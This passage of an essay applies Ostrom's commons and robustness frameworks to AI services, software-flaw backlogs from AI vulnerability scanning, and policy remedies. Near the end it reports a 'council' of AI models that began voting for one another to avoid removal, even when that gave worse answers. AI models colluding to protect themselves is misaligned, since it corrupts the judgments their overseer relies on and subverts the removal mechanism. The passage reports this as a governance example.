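The providers' incentives depend on what they stand to lose. Anderies and colleagues borrow two terms from the economist Mancur Olson. A "roving bandit" takes what it can and moves on, while a "stationary bandit" keeps the canal working and invests in improvements because it expects to collect more revenue later. Neither has to care about the users' welfare.

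### Robustness, resilience and stability

A system is robust if it keeps some desired characteristic when its parts or its surroundings fluctuate. An analyst therefore has to specify the system, the characteristic and the disturbance. For example, "this canal still delivers 80% of its usual water in a dry year" specifies all three, so someone can check it.

Resilience, a concept from ecology, is the amount of disruption needed to push a system into a different, self-sustaining state, as when a clear lake turns permanently murky. Anderies and colleagues prefer robustness for systems that people have partly designed, because it draws attention to what a system gives up for protection. A robust design usually performs somewhat worse in normal times but deteriorates less when something goes wrong.

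Robustness can require change, unlike stability in the ordinary sense, which means that little changes. For example, farmers who want a steady harvest during a drought may have to change how they share water. Anderies and colleagues suggest that institutions may need to change along with the resource.

Protection against one disturbance can also leave a system exposed to another. A small farming community may cope well with familiar droughts, then lose the workers it needs for its canals when a new road lets them leave for better jobs. The Hohokam, who lived in what is now Arizona, built a huge irrigation network to feed themselves in the desert. Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom (2003), in *Design Principles for Robustness of Institutions in Social-Ecological Systems*, speculate that running it required a social structure too rigid to cope with change, though the Hohokam's collapse could have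 had other causes.

Even deciding what counts as collapse is difficult. Anderies and colleagues count a whole system as collapsed only when both its social and ecological parts have collapsed. By that standard, people who ruin one fishery and move on to the next count as robust as long as another fishery remains. Anderies and colleagues recognize this problem and treat such behavior as a sign that people have adapted poorly to the resource they ruined.

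### Coupled infrastructure

*Institutions and the performance of coupled infrastructure systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Schlager, 2016) extended the word "infrastructure" to nearly everything in the earlier framework. It defines infrastructure as a structure that can direct flows of matter, energy or information, that people combine with other structures to produce something they value, and that takes investment to create or maintain. There are five main types. The last column of the table applies them to a software project whose contributors and reviewers use AI, an example that is not in the article.

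| Type | Meaning | Irrigation system | Software project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Structures that people build | Canals | Data centers |
| Soft | Instructions for using other infrastructure | Rules for sharing water | AI models, terms of service and project rules |
| Natural | Structures that people rely on but didn't build | The river and the slope of the land | Rivers that supply cooling water |
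| Human | Knowledge | Knowing how the canals work | Reviewers' expertise |
| Social | Relationships | Trust between farmers | Trust between maintainers |

No type of infrastructure is much use alone. A computer can't compute without software, and a canal without rules may bring nothing to the farmers at its far end. The types also affect each other through side effects, which Anderies and colleagues call spillovers. For example, lobster fishers mark their traps with painted buoys, which also let everyone see who is fishing where. The fishers can therefore monitor each other with little effort and without creating an institution for it. The effort of writing a bug report once had the same kind of spillover, because it screened out careless reports.

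The 2016 article also distinguishes two feedback loops. In the fast loop, people see the results of their actions and act differently under the same conditions. In the slow loop, the results change the conditions. For example, the fast loop operates when a reviewer skims reports after a bad week, and the slow loop operates when reviewers quit and the project rewrites its rules.

Analysts can treat infrastructure as fixed while they study the fast loop. This is reasonable for a canal that lasts decades but less so for AI models, since Vercel's customers move half their traffic off a model in about six weeks. This soft infrastructure may therefore change several times before a project has trained one new reviewer.

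Researchers still use the coupled version to study natural resources. *Integrating adaptation pathways and Ostrom's framework for sustainable governance of social-ecological systems* (Pichancourt, Brias and Bonis, 2025) combines it with Ostrom's other frameworks to build a mathematical model of hedgerow management in the Auvergne region of France. The paper uses the model to study which sequences of decisions could sustain the hedgerows as the climate changes.

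### AI companies as infrastructure providers

The robustness framework can be applied, again as an illustration, to AI delegation in a software project. The resource can be reviewers' time, and the users can be the contributors who send in work. The infrastructure includes the rules that the project's maintainers provide and the AI models that a few companies provide to contributors and reviewers.

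An AI company's computing capacity can also be a shared resource. Anderies and colleagues list processor time as an example of a resource unit, and they suggest in their 2003 paper that analysts may not need to separate resource from infrastructure in a fully engineered system such as a computer network. Treating the two as one would suit a study of agents using up a shared computing allowance. When the resource is reviewers' time, analysts need to separate them, because the AI can be running perfectly while the reviewers are exhausted.

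Contributors draw on reviewers' time through Link 1. Someone whose agents work on hundreds of projects can use up the reviewers' time on one project and continue with the others, much like fishers who deplete one fishery and move to the next.

Users pay for the models' upkeep through subscriptions and other charges (Link 2), although investors also contribute. The company decides what to maintain (Link 3). Because customers can leave, the company has a good reason to keep its service working. It has much less reason to protect reviewers' time, and it may earn more when contributors generate more reports. In Olson's terms, the company is closer to a stationary bandit than a roving one, but it is not investing in reviewers' time.

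Customers can monitor some aspects of the service better than others. They notice outages within minutes. When Anthropic's Claude failed on August 24, 2026, the fault-reporting site Downdetector received more than 1,300 reports from the United States and over 180 from India, according to Kanchwala's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*. Customers would find it much harder to notice that an update had made a model slightly worse at recognizing real bugs.

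If the terms change, farmers who run their own canal can object at the annual meeting and vote. AI customers can complain or leave, but they usually have no vote. Leaving is easy if another model can do the work, and harder if the customer's staff have lost the skill to do it without AI.

AI changes the resource in two ways. It adds to reviewers' capacity if it helps them work faster (Link 4), and it changes how contributors respond to that capacity (Link 5). In the reviewing-pool model, each extra review the pool could do attracted about 1.2 more submissions before AI and 9.9 afterward. Measuring only how much faster AI makes reviewers would miss this second effect.

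Link 6 is weak for most AI services. Customers can write instructions for their agents, but they can't repair the company's model the way farmers repair a canal. Running a downloaded model on their own machines would give them more control, but they would have to pay for the hardware and maintain it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to abruptly disable both models for all customers to comply. The Irish Times reported the next day, in *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026), that the company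 had withdrawn them.

The disturbance was political (Link 8) and affected the provider, which withdrew part of the infrastructure (Link 3). Customers who had broken no rule lost access, including Americans, whom the order didn't target. Presumably Anthropic had no reliable way to check every customer's nationality at short notice. Anderies and colleagues would call this a "missing infrastructure" problem, in which a policy depends on something nobody has built.

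Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the danger, and by its account the government's letter gave no details, so its statement alone can't settle whether the order was justified. But if Anthropic's description is right, even strong safeguards against misuse did not protect customers from a sudden political decision.

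Anderies and colleagues' 2016 article gives a technical reason to be wary of such abrupt measures. It compares Ostrom's graduated sanctions to a control system, in which rapid corrections can cause instability. A worldwide shutdown within hours leaves users no time to adjust, although a government that feared immediate harm might consider speed essential.

Two other events from 2026 gave customers different amounts of warning. The times for the outage come from Claude Status' *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Cursor, in the last row, is a programming tool that offers several companies' models. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* that OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it, because OpenAI had no confidence that SpaceX would keep to the service agreements.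 The dates and number of customers come from The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI.

| Event | Warning | Scale | Customers' options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude outage, September 29 | None | Many users couldn't sign in or start coding sessions; most services recovered in about an hour | Wait or use another company's AI |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Hours at most | All customers of both models | Use Anthropic's other models or another company's |
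| OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor, announced August 29 | 75 days, with a proposed end date of November 12 | About one million paying customers | Connect their own OpenAI accounts or choose another model |

Cursor fits more than one component of the framework because it provides infrastructure to programmers and also uses OpenAI's. Cursor's customers were not parties to the contract that OpenAI decided to end, so even a customer who watched Cursor closely could have missed the danger.

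### What a backup is worth

The effect of an interruption in AI service depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a project receives 900 items a month, and its reviewers can handle 200 by hand or 1,000 with AI. An hour without AI delays about one item. A month without it leaves a backlog of 700, which takes seven months to clear because the reviewers can handle only 100 extra items a month once AI returns. In this example, AI makes the project robust to a surge in submissions but fragile to the loss of its AI supplier.

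The project could divide its reviewers between two AI suppliers. Suppose running two systems lowers total capacity to 950 items a month. If one supplier disappears for a month, half the reviewers still handle 475 items with AI and the others handle 100 by hand. The backlog is 325 instead of 700, but clearing it still takes six and a half months because the project now has spare capacity for only 50 items a month. If everyone could move to the working supplier at once, there would be no backlog. In this example, being able to switch quickly helps far more than having two suppliers. Neither arrangement helps if one government order or one failed data center stops both suppliers.

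An interruption can also reduce demand. If contributors relied on the model that failed, they might send only 250 items that month, leaving a backlog of 50. Reviewers fare worst if they lose their own AI while contributors keep theirs.

### Whether a private service can be public infrastructure

An AI company can close anyone's account, so its service isn't a public good. One could therefore object that calling it "public infrastructure" confuses a product with a shared resource, and that customers let down by one supplier should switch to another, as they would with office software.

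The 2016 article offers a reply, although it doesn't discuss AI services. Anderies and colleagues note that people tend to say "capital" for private assets and "infrastructure" for shared ones, but that the distinction is hard to maintain. They emphasize function instead, treating infrastructure as something foundational that people value mainly as an input to many other activities. Irrigation supports this reply. An association can shut a farmer's gate, and Taiwan's associations charged fees, but their canals still count as public infrastructure in the framework.

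The reply works for identifying dependence. If thousands of projects need the same model to keep up with their reviews, its withdrawal affects them all, whoever owns the model. But a definition this broad could cover almost any popular product, so an analyst should also ask how many people would lose the service at once and how long they would take to replace it. By that test, Cursor's customers were less dependent on OpenAI than their number suggests, since they could choose another model within the same tool.

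Ownership still matters for the remedy. Taiwan's farmers paid fees to associations they had organized, whereas an AI company's customers usually have no comparable claim on the company, so advice to strengthen Link 2 is hard to follow.

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that people should have a protected legal right to use AI models because companies build them largely from knowledge that the public produced. They expect energy and network limits to lead companies to restrict access through prices, usage caps, regional limits or deals with institutions. They propose spreading AI across many smaller, more local computers, which could also make users less dependent on a few data centers.

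Their forecast of scarcity is shaky because it includes a scenario in which 1.47 billion phone users each make 60 AI requests a second at the same time. The moral argument doesn't depend on that figure. But a right to AI would protect people's access to the infrastructure without protecting the resource they reach through it. If that right made AI cheaper for contributors, reviewers could face even more submissions unless their projects also limited what people may send.

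## Mismatches between the scale of institutions and the scale of AI effects

A scale mismatch is a difference in area, speed or function between what an institution covers and the process it is meant to govern. One can arise when an institution's decisions have effects beyond its territory. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, affected customers far outside the country. More often, institutions have the opposite problem and cover too little of what they try to govern.

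Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) proposed that many failures in managing natural resources arise from scale mismatches. They count a difference in scale as a mismatch only if it does damage, such as by making the system inefficient or destroying an important part of it. Young (2002), in *Matching institutions and ecosystems*, and Folke and colleagues, in *The Problem of Fit between Ecosystems and Institutions*, treat the same problem as one of institutional fit, meaning how well institutions match the ecosystems they govern.

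### Spatial, temporal and functional mismatch

A spatial mismatch is a difference in area. *“Generality of mis-fit”?* (Keskitalo, Horstkotte and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Saami reindeer herding in Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county. A typical forest stand there covers 5 hectares, while a typical area where reindeer prefer to graze, calve or rest covers 2,197 hectares, about 440 times as much. An owner can manage one stand well without keeping the larger area usable for the herd.

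With AI delegation, the boundary of an institution's authority may be a national border. One person's agents can break into computers in 50 countries, but each country's police can make arrests only in that country. The boundary can also be a single project. GitHub's cap on open pull requests, for example, doesn't count those someone sends to other projects.

A temporal mismatch is a difference in speed. SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches* (2020) gives the example of elephants and oaks, which live long and reproduce slowly. They need consistent policies over a long period, but governments change every five or six years.

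AI delegation can produce harm too quickly or too slowly for an institution to respond well. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that when someone had published code demonstrating an attack, 88% of the attacks began within 48 hours. An organization that checks for security updates once a week has only a two-in-seven chance of checking during those 48 hours. Other harm develops slowly. A government could serve two full terms before a profession that had stopped training juniors had noticeably fewer experts.

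In a functional mismatch, an institution governs one part of a process but doesn't control the part that causes the problem. Reindeer prefer older forest, which has more of the lichen they eat in winter. Forest owners usually log a stand when it is between 70 and 120 years old, and 73% of Norrbotten's stands are younger than 70. Herders could limit herd size to prevent overgrazing, but that wouldn't make the forest older. Similarly, a software project may be able to reject reports but not control how many AI systems search its code.

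An institution can fit a process well without being the same size. Cumming and Dobbs (2020), in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, compared permits for using the Great Barrier Reef with ecological data. They found that the permits typically covered larger areas than the ecological patterns did, and they propose that effective management works this way. Keskitalo and colleagues doubt that perfect fit is possible where people use the same land for different purposes, because rules that fit forestry may not fit herding. They regard some mismatch as normal and prefer to study how to manage it.

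### Finding software flaws faster than people repair them

Finding and repairing software flaws involves all three kinds of mismatch. The sources on these flaws don't use the vocabulary of scale, so applying it here is an illustration.

By mid-November 2026, official bodies had recorded more than 100,000 new security flaws that year, more than twice the total for 2025. The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Cornelißen cites a separate, slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The research group Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise in disclosures, but allows for other causes.

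AI has become better at finding software vulnerabilities. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Anthropic's program provides an unusually detailed record of what happens after a software flaw is found. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and the table gives the totals it published for these projects on November 2 (Anthropic 2026).

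| Stage | Flaws | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Anthropic |
| Reviewed by people | 6,376 | Six outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |
| Patch installed | No count | Everyone who runs the software |

The third row isn't a subset of the second, because Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports directly, without the outside review. Anthropic says that human review is the rate-limiting step and that it has confirmed many flaws it lacks the capacity to report.

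VulnCheck counts far fewer repairs. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 4,866 more reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied, whereas the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share repaired is therefore about 4% on VulnCheck's count and 12% on Anthropic's. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement.

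### Calculating the backlog

If *a* reports arrive each day and maintainers repair *r* flaws, a backlog that starts at *B*₀ reaches the following size after *t* days:

*B* = *B*₀ + (*a* − *r*)*t*

Anthropic's more generous count provides the numbers. Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's totals for May 22, which was 164 days before the November update.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Average change per day |
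| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21.3 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18.0 |

At 3.2 repairs a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more.

This probably overstates the work, because some reports are duplicates or false alarms. But the backlog would have stopped growing only if about 85% of the new reports had needed no repair. Poireault cites an early tally from curl in which 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner weren't vulnerabilities. A report that isn't a vulnerability can still describe a bug, though, and Stenberg later wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he had found something to fix in 41 of all 45 reports.

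Many of the reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to respond, but that can't fully explain the lack of patches. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws that Anthropic reported by May 22, that would still have left 967 of those early reports without a patch more than five months later. Some may not have needed one, and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

How flaws are reported may matter as much as how many are reported. Cornelißen helps run a much smaller AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. Maintainers have reportedly fixed 80% of those flaws, even though the average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5. Cornelißen attributes the fix rate to checking every flaw and attaching a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. The comparison is too small to prove this, and the 15 projects may have had more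 time, but it suggests that finders could do some of the work that now falls to maintainers.

A patch protects only people who install it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers attribute the growth in attacks mainly to criminals quickly exploiting flaws that were already public and patched. They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. If so, releasing patches faster could increase the risk to people who are slow to update.

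Since June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has set deadlines for installing patches, as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws. Its directive is limited spatially because it covers only federal agencies, and functionally because it can't make volunteers write the patches.

### How much harm the backlog does

According to VulnCheck figures reported by Cornelißen, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 62 of the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's backlog. The true number could be lower, because VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days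 of publication in the first half of the year, and that this number wasn't growing as fast as the number of recorded flaws.

The increase in discoveries has not made each flaw more dangerous, but because the total has doubled, an exploitation rate of 1.4% still means about twice as many exploited flaws. Google, which uses a narrower count, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Attackers have also become faster, with the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

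The low share is a good reason to repair the most dangerous flaws first. Suppose 1,000 flaws arrive, attackers will exploit 14 of them, and maintainers can repair 150. If they choose at random, they will repair about two of the 14. If their 150 include ten of the 14, they will do as well as if they had repaired about 714 at random.

Choosing which reports to read first is difficult, however. In an evaluation that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, so its ratings are little help in making that choice. Maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

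CISA's directive uses more useful criteria, such as whether the affected system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers are already using the flaw. But maintainers usually don't know where other people run their software. This is another functional mismatch, because users have the information that maintainers need to set priorities.

### Polycentric governance

Elinor Ostrom and her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, answered problems of scale with polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centers of authority make rules and adjust to each other. This allows different tasks to have institutions of different sizes. In Elinor Ostrom's research on American police, for example, small departments often served neighborhoods at least as well as large ones, but it made sense for several departments to share a crime laboratory.

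Software security is already polycentric. Each project sets its own rules, companies like Anthropic have policies for disclosing flaws, platforms control accounts, and governments regulate some users. These centers adjust to each other somewhat. In a passage quoted by longform.social, Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* now says the company's teams consider a flaw's severity and the maintainers' existing workload before contacting them.

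One company's restraint can't do much, though. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with about 0.5% of the flaws recorded in 2026. Anthropic's share of the maintainers' work is probably larger, since most of its reports haven't led to a public record, but other finders could continue even if it stopped. Keskitalo and colleagues cite critics who say that accounts of polycentric governance overlook such free-riding, as well as weak accountability and unequal information. Participation also takes time and money, which puts a volunteer maintainer at a disadvantage when negotiating with large companies.

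Cumming and colleagues conclude that mismatches usually require institutional changes at more than one level. The backlog is an example. If finders halved their reports, 10.6 would still arrive each day, while maintainers would fix only 3.2. If companies that use the software paid for enough help to triple the repairs, maintainers would fix 9.7 a day, while 21.3 reports would arrive. With both changes, the backlog would grow by less than one report a day, but nobody has the authority to make both groups act.

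### Boundaries, feedback and mutual observation

In Ostrom's successful cases, boundaries were usually fairly stable, resources changed slowly enough for people to learn from experience, and users could see what others were doing. Centers of authority need much the same conditions to adjust to each other.

Digital systems undermine clear boundaries more than any of Ostrom's other design principles. A fishing village can often recognize an outsider's boat, but online one person can use many accounts, and one piece of code can run in thousands of products. A platform can partly compensate by applying a rule to every account at once, which no harbor patrol could do with boats. But the platform has to know which accounts belong to the same person, and its rule doesn't apply outside the platform.

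Fast feedback can be an advantage. A software project can compare this week's queue with last week's, while fishers may wait a season or longer to see whether a new rule works. But other things change at the same time, as they did when curl stopped paying for reports, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. A polycentric system allows projects to introduce a rule at different times in different places, and they could learn more this way if they compare results.

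Mutual observation has become harder in one way and easier in another. AI searches happen in private, so finders often don't know that someone else has already found the same flaw. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,650 in early November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

On the other hand, software can log actions at little expense, and outsiders can check some logs without visiting anyone. Anthropic's ledger is an example of how this can work even when the details must stay secret. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the full description. Nobody can realistically work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered the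 text. Withdrawn entries also stay on the list. Garrity could therefore track the company's results from outside, much as Ostrom's irrigators could watch each other's gates.

The ledger doesn't prove that Anthropic listed everything it found, and VulnCheck and Anthropic still disagree about how to count repairs. It also can't reveal duplicates when two finders describe the same flaw in different words, because their hashes will differ. A shared clearinghouse could compare the descriptions, but its list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be a target for theft by attackers.

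## Diagnosing cases instead of prescribing one remedy

A shared list of unrepaired software flaws could spare maintainers duplicate reports, but nothing like it would help a profession that has stopped training juniors. Ostrom used "panacea" for a single remedy that people prescribe for many unlike problems. *Going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies, 2007) defines a panacea in environmental policy as a blueprint for one type of governance that its supporters apply to every problem. According to *Moving beyond panaceas* (Ostrom and Cox, 2010), social scientists have particularly favored government and private ownership as panaceas.

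*A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, 2007) lists 33 variables for describing a commons, covering the resource, its units, its users and its governance. Hardin's story of the herders uses eight of them, none about governance. The story predicts well where people have no rules and seek quick profit, as with fishing fleets that strip one coast and move on to the next, but it predicts badly for Maine's lobster fishery, where fishers have lived by the same harbors for generations and watch each other's traps.

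### State control, private property and community management

Canada tried state control on both coasts. On the Atlantic side, officials managed northern cod with a flawed model and incomplete data. They assured everyone that the stock was recovering, while fishers in Newfoundland feared a collapse. In 1992, officials banned all fishing for northern cod in Canadian waters. *The Challenge of Common-Pool Resources* (Ostrom, 2008) adds that the local fishers had managed the fishery under their own rules before the government stepped in, and that they suffered for the officials' mistake.

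On the Pacific coast, officials limited how many boats could fish for groundfish (species that live near the seabed), what equipment they could use, and how much they could catch per trip and in total. Ostrom reports that the catch quotas led to widespread dumping of unwanted fish and false catch reports, and the fishery closed in 1995. If officials count only the fish that a crew brings ashore, a crew that nets too much of one species can throw the surplus overboard and still appear to comply.

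When Canada reopened the fishery, it divided the coast into more than 50 sectors, gave fishers quotas they could use or sell, and required a neutral observer on every ship to record the whole catch. Catches then stayed close to the quotas, and crews discarded fewer unwanted fish. Ostrom notes that similar quotas led to considerable underreporting where monitoring was weak. Because Canada changed several things at once, the case can't show how much the quotas, a form of private property, achieved on their own.

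Private owners can even profit by destroying what they own. Suppose a stock of slow-growing fish is worth 100 and grows by 3% a year, while money in the bank earns 5%. An owner who takes only the growth makes 3 a year, but one who sells every fish and banks the money makes 5. The mathematician Colin Clark analyzed this problem in 1973, and *Property Systems and Rights in Natural Resources* cites Clark's work on how some private owners fail to conserve.

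Community management failed for Maine's green sea urchins. Like the lobster fishers, urchin fishers in the 1980s were free to make local rules. But they came from elsewhere, shared no norms about how much to take, and exported most of the stock before local fishers or officials took much notice. Freedom to make rules helped the lobster fishers because they also had local leaders, trusted each other, and had a reason to care how the fishery would do over the next decade.

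Even the lobster fishery needed several attempts. Maine banned the harvest of egg-bearing females in the 1870s, but many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters anyway. The state later bought egg-bearing females from dealers, and a warden punched a hole in each tail to make them illegal to sell. In 1948 the state replaced the hole with a V-shaped notch, which lasts through two or three molts. Fishers then began to notch egg-bearing lobsters voluntarily and to throw back any that others had notched. The aim hadn't changed since the 1870s, but fishers could now see whether others were cooperating. The notch would have been useless if lobsters died when thrown back or if most migrated to distant harbors.

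### A diagnostic sequence for AI delegation

Ostrom compared policy to medicine, where a cure can have unexpected effects depending on what else the patient takes. She quoted a six-step procedure by Carlsson and Berkes for resources that communities and governments manage together. The steps are to define the system, identify its tasks, its participants and its links, work out which skills people lack, and then prescribe a remedy. The sequence below is an untested illustration of how that idea could be adapted to AI delegation.

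1. Name the resource that is wearing down and the people who use it.
2. Find the action situation in which the damage happens.
3. Observe the rules that people there actually follow.
4. Locate the rule that is missing or has changed, including any limit that effort used to impose.
5. Check who could change it, and at which level.
6. Choose a remedy, along with a sign that would show it failing.

The last step matters because the frameworks contain so many variables that an analyst can nearly always find one to blame after a remedy fails. So it is better to say beforehand what failure would look like.

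A sign of failure also has to lead to a revision. New Zealand first gave its fishers permanent, fixed quotas, then found that the biological models behind them needed adjusting. In 1990 it switched to shares of a total the government sets each year. Suppose the safe catch falls from 1,000 tonnes to 600. A fisher with a fixed quota of 10 tonnes could still take 10, but a 1% share would shrink to 6.

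### Job applications and public comments

Suppose an employer advertises one job and gets 2,000 applications, and a government agency proposes a rule on home heating and gets 2,000 comments. AI wrote most of the text in both cases, and each organization has time to read 200 submissions carefully. These figures are invented. In a real case, the analyst would have to observe the rules in use instead of assuming them.

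| Step | Job applications | Public consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource and users | Recruiters' time; applicants | Officials' time; anyone the rule might affect |
| Action situation | Choosing a few people to interview | Finding facts and objections that could change the rule |
| Rules in use | Recruiters skim or use software to reject most applications, so applicants send more | Officials sort comments by theme, and campaigns supply text to their supporters |
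| Missing or changed rule | The effort of writing a letter limited applications and showed interest | The effort of writing a comment made numbers a rough guide to public concern |
| Who could change it | The employer, or a job site for limits across employers | The agency for its form, the legislature for the duty to consult |
| Remedy | Replace the letter with a short, supervised work sample | Group similar comments, then read some from each group and all that fit no group |
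| Sign of failure | New hires do no better than earlier ones, or strong candidates drop out | Officials who read 100 random comments in full find a serious point that the summary missed |

Whether it is enough to read a random tenth depends on the purpose of the reading. If 100 of the 2,000 applicants would do the job well, a random 200 applications will include about ten of them, and the chance of finding none is below 1 in 30,000. This is hard on the applicants left out, but the employer can fill the job. But if only one comment mentions that a certain heater leaks gas, a random tenth of the comments has a 90% chance of missing it.

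A charge could help the employer, as it helped the reviewing pool. Since people without work can least afford to pay money, a job site could instead give everyone 20 applications a month, so that they have to choose where to apply. In the consultation, a charge would favor whoever has the most money at stake. If each comment cost $5, a company that stood to lose $1 million could submit 10,000 for $50,000, while a tenant might decide that commenting wasn't worth $5.

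Identity checks also suit hiring better than consultations. The employer has to learn who the new employee is anyway, and a check before the interview stops one person from applying under five names. But in a consultation, the agency may need to hear from people who can't safely give their names, such as an employee who knows that a heater manufacturer hid a fault. If the agency treats comments as votes, the case for checking is much stronger, because a campaign could win by inventing people. The agency therefore has to decide whether the number of comments matters before it decides whether to check identities.

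Filters, by contrast, can help the agency more than the employer. Software that groups similar texts helps the agency because 1,500 copies of one argument need only one answer, but it doesn't help an employer choose among 1,500 people with similar letters.

A filter that rejects AI-written text is riskier for the agency than for the employer. Saha and colleagues measured a 3.1% error rate for Pangram on AI-polished peer reviews. At that rate, if all 2,000 people had written their own text and used AI only to polish it, the filter would wrongly reject 62 of them. The employer would still have plenty of good candidates, though the 62 would have a fair complaint, especially if other employers used the same filter. The agency, however, might lose the comment about the gas leak.

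Recent evidence supports only part of these remedies. The British government's 2025 trial of its AI tool Consult supports using software to group comments by theme, but not trusting it to find rare comments. The EU AI Act's rules on software that ranks job applicants won't apply to employers until December 2027. Until then, rejected applicants have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

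### Four candidate panaceas in AI policy

Human approval is valuable because a person can notice something the software wasn't built to look for, refuse to go ahead, and answer for the result. It works best when decisions are few and hard to reverse, as when an AI agent is about to delete a company's records. It works less well for the employer. Approving 1,800 rejections at one minute each would take 30 hours, almost as long as reading 200 applications carefully at ten minutes each. As with oversight by clinical teams, asking questions gives more protection than signing off. Instead of approving every rejection, a recruiter could reread 50 at random in about eight hours and estimate how often the software was wrong.

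Licensing would require developers to get a regulator's permission before they release certain AI models. It can prevent harm, which matters most if one misuse could kill many people and nobody can recall a model once it is public. But licensing would do little about the flood of applications, because writing them is an ordinary task that almost any licensed model could do. British Columbia's groundfish fishery had a similar problem. Officials limited who could fish and with what equipment, but those limits didn't control what crews threw overboard.

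Supporters of openness want developers to publish their models so that outsiders can find and repair faults. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) illustrates this with a "council" of AI models that the YouTuber PewDiePie set up. The models voted on each other's answers, and any that consistently got no votes could be removed. They began voting for each other to avoid removal, even when that meant worse answers. PewDiePie could see this happening and fixed it by switching to simpler models. The example shows the value of controlling the whole system, and published code alone doesn't provide that control.

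Openness would also affect the two cases differently. If the agency published its method for grouping comments, people could check whether the grouping had lost their point, but if the employer published its filter, applicants could have their AI write whatever passed it.

Kostakis and Tympas also argue for community ownership, and their best example is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days. It then trained a Māori language model on its own hardware and wrote a license to keep others from using the data against the community. The strongest argument for this approach is that the people who supplied the data, and who have the most to lose from its misuse, decide how it is used. Te Hiku also had advantages that many AI projects lack, including a community with a shared language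 it wanted to save. Kostakis and Tympas acknowledge that large corporations have built their businesses on GNU/Linux, an open-source system created by volunteers.

### A taxonomy of commons-governed AI

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes such projects more precisely. Its taxonomy counts AI as commons-governed if a defined community pools some of the resources that AI needs and sets its own rules for them. The five layers of resources are data, computing power, models, energy, and knowledge and evaluation, which includes tests and shared software. Pairing each layer with each of Ostrom's eight design principles gives 40 cells, and an institution can be strong in some and weak in others. For example, hospitals that train a shared model without pooling patients' records tend to have clear boundaries, monitoring and a say for members, but weak graduated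 sanctions. A public computing program may monitor use well but give users little say.

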